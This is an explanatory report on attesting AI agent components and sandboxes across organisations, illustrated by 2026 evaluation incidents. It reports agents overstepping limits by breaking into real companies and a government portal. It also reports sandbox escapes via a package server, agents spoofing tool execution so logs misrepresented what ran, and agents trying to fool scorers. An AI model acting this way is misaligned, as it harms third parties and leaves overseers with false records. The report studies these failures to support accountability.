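# Did the AI agent fail, or its platform? Attesting sandboxes, skills and model versions across organisations

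## What is an AI agent made of, and what does it mean to attest a part of it?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, call tools and act in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Companies use agents to write code, read documents and answer customers. A company may rent the model from one supplier, run it on another supplier's servers and load instructions that somebody else wrote. If the agent then does damage, each supplier can blame another.

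Attestation is one proposed way to establish at least some of the facts. An attestation is a signed statement about a system that another party can check, for instance that a certain server loaded a certain version of a program. Its value depends on who measured the system and who signed the statement, so this section first describes the parts of the agent and the firms behind them.

### The parts and who controls them

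Sources differ on how to divide an AI agent into parts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists a model, a harness, tools and an environment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses model, harness and scaffold. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, uses eight layers. For locating a fault, it is useful to divide the agent where one company's control ends and another's begins.

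The **model** is a large file of numbers (the weights) produced by training. On its own, it can only take in text and put out text. In Anthropic's example of a business trip, a model without tools can read the receipt but cannot file it. Many operators use the model over the internet and never have a copy of the weights. They know a product name, which is less specific than the model version (the exact weights that ran).

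The **harness** is the software around the model that turns its outputs into actions and feeds the results back. It also keeps track of the task between model calls and can hold an action until a person approves it. Some harnesses come from model developers (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex), and some are open source.

**Skills and tools** extend what the agent can do. A tool is a service or function that the model can call, such as a database query or an email account. A skill is a package of instructions, and often scripts, that the agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Liu describes skills as plain text files that let a business review and change the agent's behaviour without retraining the model. But anyone who can edit the files can also change that behaviour. Liu recommends that institutions treat skills and plug-ins as they treat other software from outside suppliers.

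The **sandbox** limits what the agent can reach: its files, processes, network addresses and computing resources. A versioned set of such limits is a sandbox profile. The platform, meaning the company that hosts the agent, enforces it. (Liu uses "platform" more narrowly, for the channel through which customers get the agent, and puts the choice of sandbox in the harness. On a hosted service, then, the party that picks the limits and the party that enforces them may differ.)

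**Credentials** are the passwords, keys and tokens the agent uses to access other systems. The operator (the organisation that deploys the agent and on whose behalf it acts) normally grants them, and the system being accessed accepts or rejects them.

**Instructions** include the system prompt (standing text that the operator writes) and the current request. They also include, in effect, anything the agent reads as it works, even text that no supplier is responsible for. For example, an email in the inbox it is searching may contain an instruction to forward messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model may comply.

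One company can control several of these parts. Reid and colleagues note that services such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and Amazon Bedrock Agents let an organisation buy agents without having any technical staff, so it has to trust the supplier when it might otherwise have inspected the system itself.

Reid and colleagues describe an easy case, a claims-processing pipeline in which one organisation controls every agent. Suppose instead that a car insurer splits the work among several organisations. The insurer, as operator, writes the system prompt and grants the credentials. A hosting company, the platform, runs the harness and the sandbox. The model belongs to an AI company and is reached over the network. A small software firm wrote the skill for arranging repairs, which specifies the documents the agent should send. A repair firm runs a web portal where insurers upload those documents,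 and the portal keeps its own log.

One afternoon the agent uploaded a customer's whole claim file to the portal, including bank details and a medical report, when the repair firm needed only the photographs and the damage estimate. Was the skill badly written, or did somebody alter it? Did the sandbox allow an upload it should have blocked? Had the AI company changed the model that week? Some of these questions are about which bytes a machine loaded, and cryptography offers tools for answering those.

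### Hashes, signatures and reference values

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the file. If someone edits one line of the repair skill from "attach the photographs" to "attach the claim file", the skill's hash changes completely. Correcting a comma would change it just as completely, so comparing hashes shows whether two files differ but not whether the difference matters.

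A digital signature also identifies the signer, who holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for checking agents from other organisations. The system hashes the system prompt with SHA-256 and signs each agent's certificate with Ed25519, a type of digital signature. A valid signature shows who signed the text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true.

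To use these devices, an auditor compares a measurement with a reference value. A measurement is a hash of a component, taken as a machine loads it. A hash on the skill author's download page describes the published file, but the hosting company's server may have loaded a different one. A reference value is the hash that the component should have if it is the approved version. Suppose the insurer approved version 2.3 of the repair skill and recorded its hash. If the measurement from the afternoon of the upload matches, the agent loaded exactly that version, and the insurer can examine the skill it approved instead of looking for a tampered one. If the values differ, the agent loaded something else, perhaps an attacker's version or perhaps version 2.4, which the author released that morning.

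The value of a match also depends on who keeps the list of reference values. If the insurer accepts any hash the skill's author publishes, the author can change the skill and the list together, and every later measurement will match.

### Remote attestation, role by role

An auditor or the repair firm cannot walk into the hosting company's data centre and hash files. Remote attestation is the procedure for getting a believable measurement from a machine that someone else controls. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334, provides the standard vocabulary. It defines the roles and leaves the message formats to other standards. Suppose that, before it accepts uploads, the repair firm wants proof that the insurer's agent runs under an approved sandbox profile.

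The **attester** is the system whose state is in question, here a server at the hosting company. Birkholz and colleagues divide it into a target environment, such as the sandbox, and an attesting environment that measures the target. The target must not be able to tamper with the attesting environment, or it could forge a good report about itself.

The attesting environment collects claims, such as "sandbox profile: this hash", and signs them. The signed set of claims is the **evidence**.

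Evidence is of little use to someone who has no reason to trust the key that signed it. An **endorsement** provides that reason. It is a signed statement, normally from the device's manufacturer, that vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign securely. A typical endorsement is a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the chip.

The **verifier** checks the signature on the evidence, checks the endorsement, and compares the claims with the reference values under a written policy. The policy can accept any of several hashes, which helps when the hosting company runs three patched versions of the sandbox at once. The verifier then signs an **attestation result**, which may be a plain yes or no or a longer list of findings.

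The **relying party**, here the repair firm, acts on the verifier's result. It might accept the upload, accept only photographs, or refuse. It needs to trust the verifier's key, but it can leave the verifier to decide which chip makers and software suppliers to trust.

The messages can travel by two routes. In the passport model, the hosting company's server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives the result, and shows it to the repair firm and anyone else who asks. In the background-check model, the server gives the evidence to the repair firm, which forwards it unread to a verifier it chooses and gets the result back.

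Old evidence may describe a machine that has since changed, so the checking party has to establish when the attester signed it. A trustworthy clock could provide the time, but in many protected environments the clock is outside the protected area. The usual substitute is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the checking party sends and the attester must include in what it signs. This shows that the attester signed the evidence after the nonce was sent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the measurement in the evidence may still be much older than the signature, for example when a server took it at start-up weeks before, and that the machine's state may change immediately after signing. An auditor who arrives a month after the upload can't use a new nonce to obtain evidence from that time. Unless somebody requested evidence then and kept it, the auditor can only get fresh evidence, which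 describes the server as it is now.

RFC 9334 also allows one organisation to fill several roles. The hosting company could produce the evidence, supply the reference values and run the verifier. The repair firm would then have little more than the hosting company's assurance about itself, even though every message was in order and every signature valid.

### How a chip produces the report

Two kinds of hardware do most of this work. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component in a computer, typically with 24 special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend it, by a rule that TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of a widely used firmware project, gives as follows (H is a hash function and ‖ means "joined to"):

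new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Suppose a register starts at zero and the server loads the sandbox software, then the harness. The register changes to R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(sandbox)) and then to R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(harness)). The final value depends on every component and the order of loading. If someone had altered the sandbox, R₁ would be different, and no later extension could feasibly produce the expected R₂. On request, the TPM signs the register values and the nonce in a report called a quote. A verifier can then recompute the chain from a log, kept outside the TPM, of what the machine loaded, and compare the result with the signed values.

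But the TPM records only the hashes that other software sends it. In a normal start-up, code in read-only memory measures the next program before starting it, that program measures the one after, and so on up to the operating system. The chain reaches the agent only if someone extends it that far. Sokolov (2026) observes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a quote can identify a model version only if the deployment measures the model file, and that not all deployments do.

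A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates one workload from the rest of the machine. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes it as encrypting the workload's data in memory and protecting the workload from the operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, and even the hardware's owner. Intel, AMD and Arm all sell versions. When the workload starts, the hardware measures what it loads into the protected area and signs a report of that measurement with a key that nobody should be able to extract from the device. The report can also carry a short piece of data from the workload, such as a nonce or the hash of an output. The purpose is to prove to someone who cannot inspect the machine that a program "is running as expected" (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). The protection from the hardware's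 owner matters most to the insurer, because the owner is the hosting company, one of the firms that might be at fault.

### Three strengths of statement

People use "attested" for statements of very different strength. The weakest is a signed statement from the supplier. For example, the AI company signs a message that version X answered the request, the skill's author signs the package, or the agent's own software signs a log of what it did. Sokolov objects that every entry in such a log comes from the software whose integrity is in doubt. If someone had swapped the model or switched off a safety filter, the log could still be complete in form and correctly signed. A signed statement does fix what the supplier claimed and when, so the supplier cannot later change its account. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training and intended use, often provides less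 than that, since Otsuka and colleagues class it as a disclosure with no cryptographic tie to the model that a company runs.

A hash check inside the same software is somewhat better. Before the agent acts, a routine hashes the system prompt or compares the model's name with an approved one, and stops on a mismatch. Nguyen and Husain describe the checks in their simulation as "simple comparisons and hashes done in the same process, not signed reports", and say a signature would gain nothing there because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. That is right for a simulation on one machine, but there is such a party when an insurer deals with a hosting company, and whoever controls the process can change the routine along with the prompt. The check still catches accidents, careless updates and an intruder who can reach only the prompt file. Nguyen and Husain say a full system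 would also measure the program, its container (the package in which it runs) and the host machine, and let a remote party check the results.

The strongest statement is a measurement that hardware signs and an outsider judges. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a report of the US standards institute NIST, start from hardware because software and firmware offer attackers more openings and are relatively easy to modify. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) applies the point to agents. An agent may present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model on a tampered machine. Checking the credentials alone will not reveal this, but a hardware report can if it covers the model. The outsider is as necessary as the chip because RFC 9334 lets one party hold more than one role. Somebody still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the verifier, so,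 as Sokolov writes, hardware attestation moves the question of trust without removing it.

An investigator therefore has to ask, for each part of the agent, who could make a statement about it and what that statement would establish. Otsuka and colleagues warn against treating an agent's identity as one thing, because a hash of the weights, a hash of the system prompt, a certificate for a running process and an access token each identify something different. The table treats the parts of the insurer's agent separately for this reason.

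| Part | Who supplies or controls it | Who or what could attest to it | What the statement would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI company | The AI company, by signature; a TEE on the servers that run the model | Signature: the company names the version that it says answered. TEE report: the server loaded weights with this hash, provided that the report covers the weights |
| Harness | Hosting company | The hosting company, by signature; a TPM or TEE in its server | The server loaded this build of the software |
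| Skill | Software firm writes it; harness loads it | The author, by signature; the harness or a TEE workload, by measurement at loading | Signature: the author released these bytes. Measurement: the agent loaded these bytes |
| Tools | Hosting company or outside services | Whoever runs the tool | This version of the tool was in service; for an outside service, usually only its operator's word |
| Sandbox profile | Hosting company | The hosting company, by signature; a TPM or TEE that covers the profile | The server loaded this set of limits |
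| Credentials | Insurer grants them; repair firm accepts them | The issuer of the token or certificate | The issuer gave this holder this access until this date |
| Instructions | Insurer writes the system prompt; other text arrives during the task | The insurer, by signing the approved hash; the harness, by hashing the prompt at the start | The system prompt matched the approved text; the statement does not cover what the agent read afterwards |

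## Why is it hard to tell whether the agent or the platform failed?

The insurer's upload is invented, but AI companies faced the same kind of question several times in 2026, when agents they were testing broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. To tell a fault in the agent from a fault in the platform, an investigator has to know the agent's instructions, the limits the platform was supposed to enforce, and the limits it did enforce. In the three best-documented cases, the developer held most of the records containing this information, and in two of them the victims didn't know anything had happened until the developer told them.

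### An environment that did not match the prompt

Irregular builds and helps run cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Anthropic used Irregular's environments to give Claude models capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic's prompt told the model that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where the model could look for the flag. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

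The earliest incidents date from April, but nobody noticed them for about three months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own, Anthropic began to review 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation. Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not detected the break-ins.

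The three models in the six runs reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When it could not reach the simulated target, it attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,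 then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (In this report's terms, the open connection was a fault in the sandbox, not the harness.) There is a good case for that view, because the models went through an open path, used basic techniques, and had a prompt that gave them false information about where they were. But an open network can't explain why one model stopped when it recognised a real company and another did not. Anthropic concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, and cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also reports how many runs did harm, but not how many had the same open connection and did none. The second number would help show how much of the outcome was due to the models.

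The two companies that might be at fault were also the two that investigated. Anthropic held the transcripts and reviewed them with Irregular, which was also running its own investigation. When Anthropic published, it was still discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

A later and much larger search pointed towards the environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident, again in a test built by the same partner, and treats the four as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. The outlet had earlier described breaches at three laboratories that shared a vendor. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI was among the developers with an incident involving Irregular, and described it as separate from its July breach. In a similar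 case, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, though it is unclear whether the same vendor was involved.

If models from different developers fail in the same supplier's environment, the environment becomes the more likely cause. That is still an inference from a handful of cases. After the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern.

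### A sandbox that agents broke out of

OpenAI's July incident began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions told each agent to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The platform was OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says in its technical report that each run had an isolated container with no direct internet access, and that agents could install software packages from an internal server.

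Some of these limits held. On 9 July the network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package server by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, using flaws in its systems and credentials that its users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

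OpenAI's own chronology reflects less well on the company than that description, in which the agents defeated a properly configured sandbox. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to test agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but by early the next day agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The flaw that let agents out in July was new, but OpenAI already had evidence that the package server was a weak point.

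The test contributed as well. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR also concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare records to work out whose agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

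OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after the first intrusion. While following up an internal alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its own investigation.

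OpenAI and METR did not explain the agents' behaviour until 26 August, when they published their reports. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. In their reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined anyway, so it is hard to blame the sandbox alone.

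OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find solutions online, and Fortune (2026) similarly describes them looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR, after reading the agents' reasoning, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution. Hugging Face's 17,000 events could hardly have settled this, because the theft of a file looks the same under either motive.

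METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and OpenAI's own investigation. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and it could not query the research model or take data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, although METR states that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR had argued before this investigation that a full inquiry should also establish which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes.

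The independent evidence therefore covers what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI is the main source for how the sandbox was set up and how it failed. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and it reproduced the flaws together with JFrog, the maker of the package server. These checks give OpenAI's account more support than its word alone, but the platform's role still lacks independent confirmation.

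### A government portal that first refused access

In June, an OpenAI agent was doing ordinary online research into public spending on medicine. This was again an internal test, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the portal also denied some of its requests. The agent then found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

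Both the portal and OpenAI's platform had limits to enforce. The portal was supposed to publish statistics and keep its internal files closed, but a vulnerability left those files open. OpenAI's platform gave the agent the web access it needed for the task. OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" leaves open whether the platform should also have restricted the kind of request the agent could send to a website.

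The Australian government had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said its investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). So the first account came from OpenAI, which had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after the event, following a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI waited another 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts". Agency staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

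Services Australia could confirm the vulnerability by testing its own portal. It could not check for itself what the agent's instructions had been or whether the agent had tried anything else, so it depended on the evidence that OpenAI offered to provide. Companies currently decide whether to make such disclosures, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report on the Australian government's plan to make them compulsory.

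### Four kinds of fault

These cases contain three basic kinds of fault, and a fourth that mixes them.

A **wrong configuration** means the platform enforced the limits it had loaded, but those were not the limits it was supposed to have. The open internet connection in the Irregular tests is a clear example.

In a **defeated configuration**, the right limits were in place but the agent got past them, as OpenAI's agents did when they left the sandbox through an unknown flaw.

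**Misuse of permitted access** can happen without any failure of the sandbox. OpenAI's agents could leave one another messages on the package server using only the access they needed to install packages. The Australian case was mostly this kind of misuse on OpenAI's side, since the agent had legitimate access to the web and used it to attack a website, but on the Australian side a defence failed.

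Failures usually turn out to have a **combination** of causes once enough records are available. The Hugging Face breach involved an unknown flaw, misuse of permitted access, impossible tasks, and staff who let a test continue. Training also contributed. OpenAI found that earlier training runs had rewarded the research model for getting round its environment. In preliminary experiments after the incident, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used its production harness and system prompt. Outside a laboratory, the model, harness and prompt might each come from a different company.

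Telling whether a sandbox was misconfigured or the agent got around it requires a record, made beforehand, of what the limits were supposed to be. Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of whether the test had internet access, so each could sincerely have called its own version correct. If both had agreed to a reference value for the sandbox profile, they could have compared the actual configuration with it.

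It can also be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the platform or in how a customer configured it. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent ran code on a system hosted by Modal, a cloud company. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that a customer had published an access point that anyone on the internet could use, and that Modal's platform and isolation were not compromised. If so, the sandbox worked as designed and the fault lay in what the customer had built on it. An outsider who knew only that the code had run on Modal's servers would probably have blamed Modal.

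### Why the agent's own log looks the same

An agent's log is normally the harness's record of the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. Suppose the only relevant entry in the log of the insurer's agent shows that the agent uploaded the claim file to the repair firm's portal and that the portal accepted it. Any of the four faults could have produced that entry.

| Kind of fault | What could have happened | What an investigator would need besides the log |
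|---|---|---|
| Wrong configuration | The insurer had approved a sandbox profile that allowed only photographs and estimates, but the hosting company loaded an older one without that rule | The approved profile and a record of the profile that the server loaded |
| Defeated configuration | The server loaded the right profile, and the agent exploited a flaw in the upload filter | The loaded profile and the records of the filter and the network |
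| Misuse of permitted access | The approved profile allowed any upload to the portal, and the agent sent more than its task required | The approved profile, the skill and the full instructions |
| Combination | The skill vaguely asked for "the claim documents", and the profile lacked a rule that would have caught the mistake | All of the above, and the version of the skill that the agent loaded |

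The entries match because the harness records a request and its result, but usually not the rule that let the request through. A request that the sandbox should have blocked returns the same "accepted" as one it rightly allowed. Even a successful escape can look like routine work. OpenAI's agents reached the outside world through a server they were allowed to use, and METR found that they wrote messages to each other as folder names on that server.

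When a log includes the model's reasoning, an investigator can learn much more about the agent. Anthropic knew from this reasoning that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company and continued. But the reasoning is poor evidence about the platform. Someone who read only the Mythos 5 transcript would find that the prompt ruled out internet access and the model reasoned its way to the same conclusion, but both were wrong.

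The agent may also have altered the log of its own actions. Some of OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that executed their tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Every case it found was a small and obvious trial, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but it says this in a passage about training, so the two findings may concern different runs. METR's finding is more specific to the July tests, and an auditor should not assume that those transcripts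 are exact.

The transcripts were also incomplete. Most lacked a small amount of activity, partly because containers had reset, and none recorded the time of each action, so METR had to reconstruct the times. It estimates that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of what agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July. That is good coverage for a study of how hundreds of agents behaved, but an auditor who wants to know whether the sandbox blocked one particular request might need the part that is missing. The auditor would then have to check a record that the harness did not write, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they compared credentials.

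## What can a platform prove about the sandbox?

Suppose the hosting company tells the insurer's auditor that its sandbox let the agent upload only photographs and damage estimates. To check this, the auditor needs to know what the limits were, whether the server loaded them, which program enforced them, and whether the agent could have got round them. Attestation can answer the first two questions and helps with the third, but the fourth needs a different kind of evidence.

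### What a sandbox profile contains

A short sandbox profile for the insurer's agent might look like this (a real list of system calls would be longer):

```
profile: repair-claims        version: 7
files
  read:   /work/claim-8841, /usr, /lib
  write:  /work/claim-8841/outbox
network
  POST    portal.repairfirm.example/photos
  POST    portal.repairfirm.example/estimates
  POST    api.aicompany.example/model
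system calls
  allow:  openat, read, write, socket, connect, exit
credentials
  repair-portal token: held outside the sandbox
limits
  20 minutes, 1 process, 50 MB per file
```

The file rules let the agent read only one customer's claim and write to only one folder. They also prevent it from editing its own skills or settings. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this last restriction as mandatory, along with limits on network access and on writing outside the working folder. Some scripts in an agent's skill files run outside the sandbox, so an agent that could rewrite them might escape its limits.

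System calls are the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. The list above leaves out execve, the call that starts a program, so the agent can't launch anything else once the harness is running.

The access token for the repair firm's portal stays outside the sandbox, where a separate program adds it to approved requests. The agent can use the portal but can't read or leak the token.

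Even this fairly strict profile would not have protected the customer completely. The network rules check where a request goes, not what is in it, so the agent could save the medical report as an image and send it to the page for photographs. Data can also leave through the model's address, since whatever the agent reads may go to the AI company. It would be safer to copy only the photographs and the estimate into the agent's folder, so that it never had the bank details.

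It also matters which software applies the rules. A harness can inspect a command before running it, but NVIDIA points out that if the command starts another process, the harness can't monitor or control that process. Rules enforced by the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

### From a file to a signed report

An auditor needs three hashes: one for the profile, one for the container image and one for the program that enforces the rules.

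Hashing the profile is simple because it is a text file. But two files with the same rules in a different order have different hashes, so the insurer and the hosting company should first agree on a fixed layout.

A sandbox starts from a container image, which is a package of files such as the harness and the software libraries it uses. The software that builds the image hashes each of its layers, lists the hashes and then hashes the list. This final hash, the digest, identifies the whole image. The image's owner can later attach a label such as "repair-agent:latest" to a different image, so the label is not enough to identify one.

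The kernel usually enforces the sandbox's rules on files and system calls, while a separate supervisor or proxy checks network requests. The measured start-up normally ends with the kernel, so the hosting company has to extend it to cover the supervisor, the image and the profile.

The loading software must also apply the same copy of the profile that it hashed. If it hashes the file and then rereads it from disk, someone could swap the file in between, and the report would contain the hash of a profile that never took effect.

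### Four claims about enforcement

"The sandbox was attested" can mean any of four things, and a platform with evidence for only one may seem to have evidence for all four.

First, a signature and a trustworthy timestamp on the hash are enough to show that version 7 of this profile existed before the afternoon of the upload. If the insurer and the hosting company both sign the hash, neither can later present a different text as the agreed one.

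The second claim is that the server loaded the profile. A measurement taken at loading and signed by the chip is good evidence of this if it refers to the right sandbox. A server may run hundreds of sandboxes under different profiles, so the report has to identify the one used in this case.

It is harder to show that the measured program was enforcing the profile. The hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it blocks what it should, so somebody has to examine and test that build before its hash can serve as a reference value. The program must also have applied the rules to the agent's process, not just run on the same machine. It can record this by extending a register once the rules are in place. But the register's value would not change if an intruder later took over the program in memory.

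The fourth claim is that the agent had no way around the sandbox. A list of hashes can't show this, because the way around may run through something nobody thought to measure, or through a component that has the right hash but also a flaw. OpenAI's agents got out through a package server they were allowed to reach. Anthropic has observed that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody wrote down.

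The only way to look for such paths is to try them. A simple test is to have a small program inside the sandbox request a forbidden web page before the task begins and record whether the request is blocked. One such request would have revealed the open connection in the Irregular tests. Finding an unknown flaw takes skilled people, or models, who attack the sandbox for days. If they find nothing, there may still be a path that they missed in the time they had.

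Attestation does make such tests more useful, because matching hashes can show that on the day of the upload the hosting company was running the same configuration the testers had attacked. Without them, the company might be relying on a test of a sandbox it had since changed.

Testing also finds faults that a description of the product would not reveal. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four widely used agent systems, including NemoClaw, NVIDIA's secure wrapper for an existing agent. They found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four systems, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took control of the text-processing code might also get past the file access controls.

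### Scoring the barrier

Even when a profile is in force, the barriers behind it can differ greatly in strength. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project by georgebuilds from March 2026, offers a way to compare them by dividing a sandbox into seven layers. The right-hand column applies these layers to the insurer's profile.

| Layer | Question | The insurer's profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | Not stated; it depends on the server |
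| 2. Resource limits | Can the agent exhaust processor time, memory or disk? | Time, process and file-size limits, but none on memory |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | What can it read, write or delete? | One claim, one output folder |
| 4. Network boundary | What can it communicate with? | Three addresses |
| 5. Credential management | Can it see or leak secrets? | The token stays outside |
| 6. Action governance | Can it perform destructive operations? | Only uploads to the portal |
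| 7. Observability and audit | Can anyone see what it did? | Nothing; the profile does not require a log |

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. At 0 there is no barrier. At 1 the barrier depends on the agent's cooperation, like a setting that tells programs to use a proxy but that they can ignore. At 2, software enforces the limit and the agent cannot bypass it from inside, although an administrator could reconfigure it. At 3, the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it is in place. At 4, the thing to be protected does not exist inside the sandbox: a sandbox with no network device has no network rule to break. (A second score, from 0 to 3, records how finely the user can set each limit.)

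E2B, a cloud sandbox service, shows why a single grade would mislead. It scores 4 for isolation because each agent has its own small virtual machine, but 1 for credentials because the agent can freely read the settings that contain secrets. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, which gives a false sense of security. The suggested remedy is to combine products and take the higher score at each layer, but somebody would have to test whether the products work as well together as they do separately.

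TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that nearly all of these scores come from documentation rather than live tests, although the project includes a probe for testing a live sandbox. The piece also tries to score the sandbox from OpenAI's July incident. The network boundary looks like a 2, but OpenAI's public statements gave too little detail to score the file boundary or the resource limits.

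That exercise also shows a weakness in the scale, which is that a score describes the kind of barrier but is a poor guide to whether a particular barrier will hold. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. OpenAI's network boundary would have met the network requirement, but agents broke through it using an unknown flaw.

### NVIDIA's OpenShell and Sentry

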